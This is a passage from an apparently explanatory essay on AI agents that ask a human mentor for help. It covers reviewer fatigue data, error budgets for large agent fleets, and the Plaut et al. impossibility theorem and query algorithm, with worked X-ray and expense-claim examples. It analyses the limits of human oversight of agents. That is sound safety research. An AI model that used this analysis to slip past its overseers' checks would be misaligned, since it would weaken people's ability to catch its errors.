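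Turan says the peak follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. Turan also makes generous assumptions about the reviewer. Anthropic's testers started at about 17% and fell to about 5%, well below the minimum Turan assumes. Nobody has yet measured the whole curve for people supervising AI agents.

### Radiologists and medical reminders

These assumptions can be checked against medical data, which include confirmed outcomes that the data on approvals lack. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019) examined 5,191 CT scans of the bowel that seven radiologists at two British hospitals had read for polyps and cancer. Follow-up procedures confirmed a polyp or cancer in 12.3% of the patients whose scan was the radiologist's first of the day, but in 7.6% of those whose scan was the fifth or later. The odds of a confirmed finding fell by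 7% with each successive scan.

About 90% of the suspected findings that doctors followed up proved real, whether the scan was read early or late in the day. So the radiologists did not raise more false alarms as the day went on, but they appear to have missed more real findings. Those who read more slowly than their colleagues found more. The study was observational, and more urgent cases may have been read first, although both hospitals normally read scans in date order. Obaro and colleagues recommend a break after four scans. A scan with no polyps took about half an hour on average, so detection declined after a few hours of demanding work, without hundreds of requests.

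This supports the assumption that quality falls, but not that the total peaks. Reading a fifth scan still reveals polyps that would otherwise have been missed, so the total keeps rising. Fatigue that builds up over a day worsens only the later answers. Extra queries reduce the total only if they also worsen the answers to queries the mentor would have received anyway, for example by pushing a dangerous one to the end of a long queue.

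Reminders on a doctor's screen come closer to that situation, because several compete for attention during the same visit. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, on matters such as vaccinations and cancer screening. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If we count the acceptances from one reminder per visit as 1, two reminders would produce 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, three 1.47 and four 1.37. Six would produce 1.01, hardly more than one reminder. The median clinician received 3.2 per visit, close to the peak.

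The calculation assumes that the 30% drop applies at every level and that the reminders caused it, but Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians with different patients. Accepting a reminder is also not always correct, because doctors often have good reasons to override one.

The same study suggests that repetition matters more than general fatigue. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and responses to six new reminders showed no consistent decline over the following months. But more than a quarter of all reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower chance of acceptance. An agent that stores its mentor's answers can at least avoid repeated queries.

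## Why asking less often can make catastrophe nearly certain

When 10,000 agents share one mentor, they take more than 99.99% of their actions without asking anyone. Agents in a larger fleet have to be more reliable on those actions.

### The error budget

Suppose each unsupervised action carries the same small chance p of catastrophe, independently of all the others. If N agents each take T actions, the fleet avoids catastrophe only if all NT actions go well. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

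1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

When the chance of catastrophe is small, it is about p × NT. An owner who will accept a 1% chance therefore needs p to be no more than about 0.01/(NT). If 10,000 agents each take 2,000 actions a day, they take 7.3 billion actions in a year, so p has to stay below about 1.4 in a trillion.

| Agents (N) | Actions in a year | Highest tolerable risk per action | Ceiling on the query rate with one mentor |
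|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730,000 | 1.4 in 100 million | 24% |
| 100 | 73 million | 1.4 in 10 billion | 0.24% |
| 10,000 | 7.3 billion | 1.4 in a trillion | 0.0024% |

A fleet 100 times as large has to be 100 times as reliable per action while asking for help a hundredth as often per action. Keeping the chance of catastrophe under 1% for two years instead of one also halves the tolerable risk per action, even if a mentor stays available and the limit on the query rate stays the same.

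Nobody could confirm such a low risk by watching the fleet. To be 95% confident that p is below 1.4 in a trillion, the owner would need to see about 2.2 trillion actions without a catastrophe, which would take these 10,000 agents 300 years. Extrapolating from a smaller test can shorten the wait. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt in a small test was to produce a harmful output, then used the most dangerous prompts to predict the risk from the worst prompt in a larger sample. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They report success for samples up to 1,000 times larger than the test, so a forecast for 7.3 billion actions would need a test of at least 7 million. The method also assumes that the test resembles what the agents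 will meet in use.

The assumption of independence is clearly wrong when all the agents in a fleet run the same model, because they will tend to misjudge the same situations. In the extreme case, all 10,000 agents fail together or not at all. The chance of any catastrophe is then no higher than for a single agent, but each failure produces 10,000 catastrophes. However the agents' failures are related, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most p × NT, where p is the average risk per action. A budget of 0.01/(NT) therefore always keeps that chance at or below 1%, though it is sometimes stricter than necessary.

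Evidence on ordinary failures suggests that risk does not compound quite as the formula assumes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task, but later concluded that the rate probably declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same apparent decline. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones. If the long tasks were about four times as long, a constant risk would have reduced it to about 34%. One model did worse than a constant risk would predict, succeeding on 22% of long tasks instead of 33%. This dispute makes little difference to the budget, which needs only the average risk.

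The variation in risk between situations matters more. Jones and colleagues observe that much of the risk often comes from the few most dangerous prompts. If the same holds for agents' actions, rare queries could remove much of the risk. If nearly all the danger in 7.3 billion actions lay in 100,000 of them, and the agents could recognise those, a single mentor would be enough, since one mentor can answer about 175,000 queries a year. A small number of queries can therefore be useful, but how useful depends on what an agent can work out about the situations in which it doesn't ask.

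### Total regret instead of average regret

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues score each action by its chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Because each chance accounts for everything that came before, multiplying them gives exactly the chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe, even if the actions depend on one another.

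Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. For a mentor at 99% and an agent at 96%, regret is 0.031, almost the same as the plain difference of 0.03. The two measures diverge when the agent does badly. A regret of 1 means the agent avoids catastrophe 37% as often as the mentor, and a regret of 10 means it does so about 1/22,000 as often.

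On this scale, low average regret does not protect an agent. Standard algorithms typically guarantee a total regret of roughly the square root of T, the number of actions, which is 1,000 over 1,000,000 actions. An agent whose regret actually reached 1,000 would survive e^(−1,000) times as often as its mentor, which is practically never. Plaut and colleagues therefore require subconstant regret, meaning that total regret tends to zero as the number of actions grows.

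A second measure adds up the differences in risk instead of comparing logarithms. Plaut and colleagues interpret it as the total amount of irreversible damage, and they want it to tend to zero as well. It suits a case like lost patient records, where a second loss is as bad as the first.

### Local generalization

An agent that seldom asks has to reuse old answers in new situations, so it needs some reason to believe that they still apply. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and call this local generalization. Let x be the agent's present situation and x′ an earlier one in which it asked. Let π(x) be the action the mentor would take in x, and μ(x, y) the chance that action y avoids catastrophe in x. The assumption is:

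|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

The left-hand side compares doing what the mentor would do now with copying what the mentor did before. The constant L limits how quickly an old answer can lose value as situations become less alike.

In their example, a doctor has told the agent that it can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the next patient has a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If L were 0.1 per millimetre (an invented figure), ignoring the new spot would add at most 0.01 to the risk of catastrophe. For an 8 mm spot the limit would be 0.5, so the doctor's earlier answer would be little help.

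One objection is that risk can jump, for example if every spot over 3 mm is dangerous. Plaut and colleagues reply that the two spots are then not really similar, and that a better description of the situation would place them far apart. They add that the agent doesn't need to have that description or know L, as long as it can tell how far it is from the nearest relevant situation in which it asked. This preserves the assumption, but the agent now has to judge similarity correctly. An agent that judged it by size alone would regard the 3.1 mm spot as familiar and would not ask.

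Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because without one the agent can fail even when the mentor is very simple. Suppose that situations fall at random into 10,000 cells. The mentor takes action 1 in one special cell and action 0 in all the others, and any departure from this causes a catastrophe. With 1,000 queries, the agent has at most a 10% chance of finding the special cell. If it doesn't find the cell and always takes action 0, it will almost certainly fail, because the special cell comes up about 100 times in 1,000,000 actions. If it tries action 1 somewhere instead, it will almost certainly be wrong. The agent therefore causes a catastrophe about 90% of the time, and this figure tends to 100% as the ratio of cells to queries grows.

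### The impossibility theorem

Local generalization alone does not solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's queries grow sublinearly, its worst-case regret grows without limit as the horizon grows, even when the mentor never causes a catastrophe. If regret is measured as the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, the worst case tends to 1, which means the agent almost never survives even though the mentor always does.

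The result holds even if the agent knows L and sees the whole list of situations in advance. The situations arrive at random, so no opponent is choosing them. The agent's only disadvantage is that the theorem sets no limit on how complicated the mentor's policy may be.

The proof builds an environment in which old answers are of almost no use:

1. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions.
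2. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into f(T) equal cells. For each cell, toss a coin to decide which action is safe there. The mentor knows how every toss came out.
3. The safe action never causes a catastrophe. The wrong action carries a risk that is zero at the edges of the cell and rises steadily to L/(2f(T)) in the middle.

The risk must fall to zero at the edges of a cell because neighbouring cells may have opposite safe actions, and under local generalization the risk cannot jump suddenly at the border. In the middle, the risk is as high as L allows. A wrong action carries an average risk of L/(4f(T)) over a cell.

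When the agent asks about a cell, it learns which action is safe there but nothing about any other cell. In cells it hasn't asked about, it can only guess, and about half its guesses are wrong.

With T = 1,000,000 actions, 10,000 cells, 1,000 queries and L = 1, the agent does best to put each query in a different cell, which leaves 9,000 cells where it has not asked. About 900,000 of its actions fall in those cells, and about 450,000 of them are wrong. The number is unlikely to be much lower, because each cell is like a coin toss and 9,000 tosses almost always come out close to even. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so these risks add up to 450,000/40,000 = 11.25. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

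Judged by average regret, this agent would look excellent, at about one part in 89,000 per action.

For the proof to work, the cells must outnumber the queries but not the actions. With 1,000 cells, the agent could ask once in each and never guess. With 1,000,000 cells, it would guess nearly every time, but a wrong guess would carry an average risk of only 1 in 4 million, and the agent would have about an 88% chance of surviving. The proof sets the number of cells to the square root of (queries × actions), which is about 31,600 here. When queries grow sublinearly with actions, this number grows faster than the queries and more slowly than the actions.

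For any given horizon, this construction is most dangerous when it has twice as many cells as queries. The agent then guesses on half its actions and gets a quarter of all its actions wrong. Each wrong action carries an average risk of L/(8 × queries). If q is the query rate, the total risk is L/(32q), and the chance of survival is about e^(−L/(32q)). The table uses L = 1.

| Query rate | Queries in 1,000,000 actions | Cells | Agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
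|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 200,000 | 73% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 4.4% |
| 0.24% | 2,400 | 4,800 | about 1 in 450,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | less than 1 in 10 trillion |

An agent that always asks about 10% of its actions has a 73% chance of avoiding catastrophe, however long it runs. If the query rate tends to zero, so does that chance. This is why the theorem's condition is that the number of queries grows sublinearly. When 100 agents share one mentor, each can ask about at most 0.24% of its actions (the third row). Such an agent, learning alone in this environment, would be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

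### How far the theorem applies to real tasks

The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that any agent that asks at a sublinear rate fails in some environment. Within the family of environments that the proof uses, such an agent usually fails. The agent in the example survives 1 time in 77,000 on average over all the ways the coins could fall, so its chance of survival is at least 1% in fewer than one in 700 of those patterns.

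The family is very unusual, however. The mentor's policy amounts to a list of 10,000 coin tosses that no rule can summarise, and the list must grow with the horizon. A pharmacist would face a similar problem if they had to choose between two drugs for each of 10,000 genetic variants, with no pattern from one variant to the next. Most expertise is more orderly, so the theorem does not directly apply to typical tasks. Its conclusion also no longer holds if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in the standard setting, which has no catastrophes.

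The mentor in the theorem can demonstrate only one action at a time, whereas a real pharmacist could hand over the whole list in reply to the first question.

The agent also gets feedback only from its queries. In the example, a wrong action usually does no harm and leaves no trace, whereas hospitals and airlines learn a good deal from near misses. Plaut and colleagues accept that an agent may sometimes notice a near miss, but think it unrealistic that it could observe the exact risk. Even if near misses were 1,000 times as common as catastrophes, and the agent switched to the other action after its first near miss in a cell, it would still have nearly a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting the catastrophe first in each of its 4,500 wrong cells. It would finish the run without a catastrophe less than 2% of the time.

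Doing nothing doesn't solve the problem either. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act, at no risk. The agent can stay safe indefinitely this way, but if every new situation is far from anything it has experienced, it has no safe way to find out where acting would be worthwhile, and even sublinear regret is impossible.

How soon catastrophe becomes likely depends heavily on L, whose value the theorem does not specify. With L = 0.01 instead of 1, the agent with 10,000 cells and 1,000 queries would have an 89% chance of survival. If an agent with that L asked T^(2/3) queries over T actions, its chance of survival would stay above 37% until T reached about 33 billion, even with the most dangerous number of cells. At 2,000 actions a day, one agent would take 45,000 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 10,000 would take four and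 a half years. The calculation applies to the fleet only if its agents share every answer and so learn as a single agent.

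## An algorithm that asks less and less often without causing catastrophe

The mentor in the impossibility proof follows a list of coin tosses, so asking about one cell reveals nothing about the others. An agent can do much better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues (presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025), also gives an algorithm whose total regret and query rate both tend to zero as the horizon grows. According to their conference slides, an agent that could learn the mentor's policy in a world without catastrophes can also learn it in a world with them, if it can ask for help and transfer knowledge between similar situations.

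That result covers only safety. The paper leaves open whether an agent can also collect nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking less and less often in an environment that never resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) proves that it can. It also simplifies the algorithm and reduces the number of queries.

### How complicated the mentor may be

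A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and a policy class is the set of policies the mentor might be following. The agent knows the class but not which policy in it is the mentor's. For spots on an X-ray, the class might contain, for every cut-off c, the policy "refer the patient if the spot measures at least c millimetres, otherwise ignore it". The agent then has to find the mentor's cut-off or get close to it.

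Learning theorists measure the complexity of a class by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. The class of cut-off policies has a VC dimension of 1. A single spot can be referred or ignored depending on the cut-off, but with two spots of 3 mm and 7 mm, no cut-off refers the smaller and ignores the larger. Policies that refer spots between a lower and an upper limit have a VC dimension of 2. The coin-toss mentors with 10,000 cells have a VC dimension of 10,000. The impossibility proof depends on letting the VC dimension grow with the horizon, while the positive results require it to stay fixed.

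The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure. Suppose an opponent chooses each new situation after seeing the learner's earlier guesses, and may call any guess wrong as long as some policy in the class fits all the answers so far. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on even the best learner. With cut-offs, the opponent can present a 5 mm spot, call the guess wrong, move to the middle of the remaining range, and repeat. The opponent can keep halving the range forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite even though the VC dimension is 1. If the cut-off can take only 1,024 values, the Littlestone dimension is 10, because the range can be halved only ten times.

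Few real environments are that hostile. The alternative is to assume smooth inputs, which means the opponent can choose only the probabilities of different situations and cannot concentrate them too much. No set of situations may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline, such as a uniform distribution, where σ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose spots range from 0 to 10 mm and σ is 0.1. Under the uniform distribution, one spot in 1,000 falls in any given range 0.01 mm wide, and the opponent can raise this to at most one in 100. Once the learner has narrowed the cut-off to such a range, it is wrong about at most 1% of spots.

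The algorithm works if the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth, or if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, whatever the inputs. The same conditions make learning possible in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough when an opponent can choose any inputs.

A separate algorithm works for some classes of problems in which situations lie on a line and the mentor changes action only a limited number of times along it. The agent divides the line into short intervals, asks once in each, and reuses the answer there. After it has used an interval a set number of times, it splits the interval in two. The half in which it asked before keeps the old answer, and the agent asks again only when a situation falls in the other half. The opponent can still force mistakes by choosing situations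 near a point where the mentor changes action, but only in ever shorter intervals, where local generalization makes mistakes less and less dangerous.

If the line has length 1, L = 1, the mentor has one cut-off and the agent starts with 10,000 intervals, then over 1,000,000 actions this algorithm asks at most 50,000 times and raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 4 percentage points. Against the worst coin-toss mentor, an agent that asks equally often has only about a 54% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

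### What the agent does at each step

The main algorithm combines an ordinary learner, which the agent follows by default and which would do well if no mistake were serious, with a check that stops the agent from following it in unfamiliar situations.

The learner keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight. The agent separately keeps a memory of the cases in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar. Its designers choose a distance ε, beyond which a situation counts as unfamiliar, and a number k of random queries to expect over the whole run. Each step then goes as follows:

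1. The learner proposes an action. It picks at random, and the chance of each action is the total weight of the candidates that favour it.
2. The agent looks in its memory for the nearest case in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If this case is farther away than ε, or if no such case exists, the agent asks. It takes the mentor's action and adds the case to its memory.
4. If the case is within ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
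5. Whether or not the situation is familiar, the agent also makes a random query with probability k/T, in order to correct the learner. The learner multiplies the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the mentor by 1/e, or about 0.37, and then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

If steps 3 and 5 both call for a query, the agent asks only once.

The random queries are necessary because the agent gets no other feedback. Without them, the learner could keep making the same mistake in situations the agent considers familiar. They have to be random because the proof uses them as a fair sample of everything the agent does. Questions about unfamiliar situations are not a fair sample, so the algorithm doesn't use them to train the learner.

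### Six spots on an X-ray

Suppose the mentor refers spots of 6 mm or more, and ε is 0.5 mm. The learner starts with five candidate cut-offs (4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 mm), each with a weight of 20%. The proposals in the table are one possible outcome of the learner's random choices.

| Spot | Learner proposes | Nearest stored case with that action | What the agent does | Mentor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
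| 3.0 mm | ignore | none | asks, ignores the spot, stores the case | ignore |
| 3.3 mm | ignore | 3.0 mm | ignores the spot without asking | ignore |
| 8.5 mm | refer | none | asks, refers the patient, stores the case | refer |
| 5.8 mm | refer | 8.5 mm | asks, ignores the spot, stores the case | ignore |
| 6.1 mm | ignore | 5.8 mm | ignores the spot without asking | refer |
| 6.2 mm | ignore | 5.8 mm | ignores the spot, but makes a random query | refer |

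The learner is wrong at 5.8 mm, but the distance check catches the error because the only "refer" case in memory is 2.7 mm away. The learner is wrong again at 6.1 mm, and this time the agent follows it because the mentor ignored a spot only 0.3 mm smaller. The agent doesn't find out about this mistake, which adds at most 0.03 to the risk of catastrophe if L is 0.1 per millimetre.

The learner makes the same mistake on a 6.2 mm spot, and a random query exposes it. The combined weight of the 7 and 8 mm cut-offs drops from 40% to about 20%, so the learner is now half as likely to propose ignoring a spot of this size.

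In the later paper's version, the agent follows its own proposal even after randomly querying the mentor in a familiar situation, so it still ignores the 6.2 mm spot. A sensible designer would have it follow the mentor after these queries, and the bounds would still hold.

The agent sometimes has to ask the mentor even when it has a similar case in memory. If the learner had correctly proposed a referral at 6.1 mm, the agent would have asked, because the nearest "refer" case was 2.4 mm away. The case at 5.8 mm is closer, but the mentor chose the other action in that case, so it is no evidence that a referral is safe.

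### How the bounds come about

The learner makes a mistake when it proposes an action that differs from what the mentor would do. If the situation is unfamiliar, the agent asks the mentor and the mistake does no harm. If it is familiar, the mentor chose the proposed action in a case within distance ε, so by local generalization the mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. Total regret is therefore at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

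How many mistakes will there be? If someone told the learner the right action after every step, a suitable learner would make at most d mistakes in a class with Littlestone dimension d, however long the run. With VC dimension d and smooth inputs, the number would be of the order of d log T + 1/σ. In fact the learner sees the right action only at the random queries, which make up a share k/T of all steps. Each random query stands for T/k actions, so the expected number of mistakes is larger by that factor. With d = 10, 1,000,000 actions and 10,000 random queries, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes on the queries, each of which stands for 100 actions. That gives an expected total of at most 1,000 mistakes. In general:

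total regret ≤ Lε × (T/k) × learning term

The learning term is d in the Littlestone case and roughly d log k + 1/σ in the smooth case. It grows at most logarithmically with the horizon.

This bound adds up differences in risk. If regret is instead the difference in logarithms, the bound has an extra factor that becomes large when some action leaves little chance of avoiding catastrophe. The earlier paper avoids this by requiring the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step to stay above a minimum. Plaut and colleagues add that the mentor in a high-stakes application should be safe almost all the time, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should deploy the agent.

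The agent makes about k random queries. It also asks about unfamiliar situations in which the learner's proposal is wrong, and these queries can't outnumber the learner's mistakes. The remaining queries are about unfamiliar situations in which the proposal is right. Any two of these situations with the same action must be more than ε apart, since otherwise the earlier one would have made the later one familiar, so only a limited number fit in a bounded space. On a 10 mm line with ε = 0.5 mm, at most 20 fit per action. If each situation is described by two such measurements, roughly 400 fit, and with ten measurements, roughly 10 trillion. The number grows as 1/ε^n, where n is the dimension of the situation space, or the number of measurements needed to describe a situation.

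It is tempting to apply this spacing argument to all the unfamiliar situations, but Plaut and colleagues point out that it fails when the proposal is wrong. After storing the 5.8 mm spot as "ignore", the agent will ask again about a 5.9 mm spot if the learner proposes a referral. Only the limit on the number of mistakes keeps such repeated questions in check. Apart from constants, the total is:

queries ≈ k + (T/k) × learning term + 1/ε^n

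The two settings pull in opposite directions. A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous but makes more situations unfamiliar, while a larger k reduces the number of mistakes but takes more of the mentor's time. To see whether regret and the query rate can both tend to zero, write k = T^a and ε = T^(−b), and leave out the learning term:

- Regret is about T^(1−a−b), which tends to zero if a + b is greater than 1.
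- Queries number about T^a + T^(1−a) + T^(nb), which is sublinear if a is between 0 and 1 and nb is less than 1.

In one dimension, a = 3/4 and b = 1/2 meet all the conditions. Regret then falls as T^(−1/4) and queries grow as T^(3/4). If the horizon grows 10,000-fold, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and queries grow 1,000-fold, so the query rate also falls to a tenth.

For any dimension n, Plaut and colleagues choose k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Then a + b exceeds 1 by 1/(2n+2), so regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The spacing term is T^(2n/(2n+2)), slightly smaller than k, so most queries are random and the total number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). In the ICML version of the earlier paper, queries grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)).

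| Dimension (n) | Queries, earlier paper | Regret, earlier paper | Queries, later paper | Regret, later paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(5/6) | T^(−1/3) | T^(3/4) | T^(−1/4) |
| 2 | T^(9/10) | T^(−1/5) | T^(5/6) | T^(−1/6) |
| 10 | T^(41/42) | T^(−1/21) | T^(21/22) | T^(−1/22) |

The later algorithm makes fewer queries, but its regret bound falls slightly more slowly. The two formulas allow better exponents than the ones it uses. In one dimension, setting k = T^(2/3) and ε = T^(−2/3) would give regret of T^(−1/3) with only T^(2/3) queries, which matches the earlier paper's regret with fewer queries than either paper. The possible gain shrinks as the dimension rises. In ten dimensions, every version needs almost as many queries as there are actions, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large.

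These bounds are for an agent with two possible actions. With more, the agent can run a separate learner for each action to predict whether the mentor would choose it. The bounds then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A robot that never leaves its charging station may avoid every catastrophe, but it gets no work done. The later paper therefore considers agents that must also earn reward in a Markov decision process, where the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken, perhaps with some randomness. Nothing resets the agent, and it may be unable to return from some situations.

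Regret is now the difference in expected total reward between two separate runs of T steps, one by the mentor and one by the agent, both starting in the same situation. Many earlier guarantees instead compare the agent with a good policy that starts from the agent's current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell incurs no regret, since all its remaining actions earn the same reward. With two separate runs, the mentor can be in Heaven while the agent is in Hell, and their rewards then differ by nearly 1 at every step.

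Plaut and colleagues reach their result through three reductions. A reduction is a method for turning any algorithm that solves one problem into an algorithm that solves another:

1. **Rare feedback.** Start with any learner that expects to see the right action after every step, and show it the right action only at k random steps. It makes up to T/k times as many mistakes.
2. **Avoiding catastrophe.** Add the distance check, so that each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk.
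3. **High reward.** Leave the algorithm as it is. The reward it loses is at most T times the bound on its total catastrophe regret, plus the number of mistakes.

Because the reductions work for any suitable learner, someone who finds a better one can plug it in without a new proof.

Avoiding catastrophe in one environment doesn't ensure high reward there, as the robot on its charging station shows. The last reduction still works because the guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The agent observes only the mentor's answers, never the risk, so it behaves the same way under all of these definitions. Whoever analyses the agent can therefore choose the definition afterwards.

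Suppose "avoiding catastrophe" means that the robot's battery is more than half full in its next situation. The guarantee then implies that the robot ends up in such situations nearly as often as it would if it copied the mentor at every step. The same holds for any other set of situations, and the set can change from step to step. Adding up the small differences over the run shows that the agent's chance of being in any given set of situations is never far below the mentor's.

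For example, suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and over 1,000,000 actions the total catastrophe regret is at most 0.01 and the agent makes 1,000 mistakes. At every step, the agent's chance of being in any given set of situations is then within one percentage point of the mentor's. The agent loses at most 0.01 per step from being in worse situations, or 10,000 in total. It loses at most 1 each time it chooses a worse action in those situations, or 1,000 for all its mistakes. The total loss is at most 11,000, or 1.1% of the highest possible reward. In one dimension, lost reward grows as T^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor, so the loss per action tends to zero along with the query rate.

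Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible errors and infinitely many situations. Related 2019 proofs by Vanessa Kosoy and by Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues also gave agents outside help, but covered only a finite number of situations, so an agent could eventually ask about all of them.

The result on reward needs a stronger form of local generalization. When the agent copies an answer from a similar case, the probabilities of all the possible next situations must stay nearly the same, not just the risk. This can fail even where nothing is dangerous. For example, a driver might pass an obstacle on the left if it is slightly right of the lane's centre, and on the right if it is slightly left. When the obstacle is almost exactly in the middle, both choices are safe, but they take the car to different places, which the assumption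 does not allow. Plaut and colleagues answer the similar problem of sudden jumps in risk by saying that a better description would place the two cases far apart, and that answer would apply here too.

### Assumptions, objections and replies

The assumption that the agent can measure distance exactly is also the one most likely to fail in practice. Plaut and colleagues argue that measuring distance is easier than building a full description in which similar situations lie close together. But they compare it to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. According to the earlier paper, it is unknown whether existing detectors measure the right kind of distance. If a detector classifies an unfamiliar situation as familiar, the agent follows the learner there, and Lε no longer limits the damage.

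The agent must also know a policy class that contains the mentor's policy. A doctor's judgment may not fit any class simple enough to have a small VC dimension. If the mentor's policy lies outside the class, the learner may never stop making mistakes. Suppose it is wrong on 1% of 1,000,000 actions, with ε = 0.001 and L = 1. The bound on total regret is then 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, which is too weak to rule out a catastrophe, since one certain catastrophe amounts to a regret of 1. Plaut and colleagues call the policy-class assumption standard but limiting, and leave relaxing it to future work.

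They say the same about the assumption that the agent observes everything relevant. Two patients may have identical X-rays while only one has a family history of cancer that is missing from the record. The agent measures zero distance between the two cases, so it will not ask about the second patient, even though a doctor who knew the history would decide differently.

As written, the algorithm needs to know the horizon in advance, because k and ε depend on it. Both papers suggest a standard remedy called the doubling trick, in which the agent assumes a short horizon and, when it reaches the end, starts a new stage with a horizon twice as long. This keeps the number of queries sublinear but weakens the safety guarantee. The risk from the first stage never goes away, so total regret can no longer tend to zero. If each stage's regret bound falls as T^(−1/4), the bounds for all the stages add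 up to about 6.3 times the first one. The owner can make that total as small as they like by making the first stage long enough, but they have to choose its length before the agent begins. The reward guarantee weakens in the same way, since the loss per action can be kept small but need not tend to zero.

Plaut and colleagues do not defend their assumptions about the mentor in the same detail. In both papers the mentor may be imperfect but follows one fixed policy and always answers before the agent acts. Real mentors get tired, and a single bad answer can have lasting effects. If a tired doctor answers "ignore" for an 8 mm spot, the case stays in memory, and the agent can then ignore spots from 7.5 to 8.5 mm without asking whenever the learner proposes ignoring them.

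The bounds also don't limit how many queries arrive at once. An agent with an empty memory finds almost every situation unfamiliar, so many of the questions it asks for that reason come early, and the model doesn't account for questions waiting to be answered. The later paper acknowledges that a mentor may not always be available and proposes research on agents that learn cautiously without one, for example from bad but not catastrophic experiences.

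The amount of computation required is a more immediate obstacle. For a class with VC dimension d, the learner's list may need up to (41T)^d candidates. With T = 1,000,000, that is 41 million candidates for d = 1 and about 10^76 for d = 10, and the learner has to consult the whole list at every step. Plaut and colleagues call the algorithm "not ready for practical usage". They note that other researchers have found ways to avoid such lists in ordinary online learning, and they hope the same techniques will work here.

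*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) tested a related approach on real question-answering datasets, using a classifier with an adjustable setting for how readily it guesses. The classifier used text embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Such embeddings are an obvious candidate for the distance measure that Plaut's algorithm needs, but a distance that works for sorting questions may not reflect which actions are dangerous.

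## Bayesian agents that ask when their hypotheses disagree

A Bayesian agent keeps several hypotheses about what the mentor would do or how the world works, and asks when the plausible ones disagree. Each hypothesis has a weight, the probability the agent assigns to its being true. The starting weights are the prior, and the weights after some evidence are the posterior. After each observation, the agent multiplies each weight by how probable that observation was if the hypothesis is true, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

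The results in this family assume that the true hypothesis is on the agent's list. The list can be infinite. For example, it might include every program of a certain kind that computes a policy, with the weight halving for each extra bit of program length. A longer list makes the assumption easier to believe but leaves less weight for the true hypothesis, and the limits on queries depend heavily on that weight.

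### Three hypotheses about one mentor

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an agent that tries only to act as its mentor would. The mentor may act partly at random, so each hypothesis gives a probability for every action. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by weight. It keeps one only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
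2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. It asks the mentor with whatever probability is left over.

If the remaining hypotheses agree, the lowest probabilities add up to 100% and the agent doesn't ask.

Suppose an agent handles expense claims that arrive without a receipt. It gives equal weight to three hypotheses: that the mentor approves 90%, 50% or 10% of such claims. The 90% hypothesis is true, and α is 1%. The table shows one possible run.

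| Mentor's answers so far | Weight of 90% | Weight of 50% | Weight of 10% | Chance of asking about the next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 80% |
| 1 approval | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 80% |
| 2 approvals | 75.7% | 23.4% | 0.9% | 40% |
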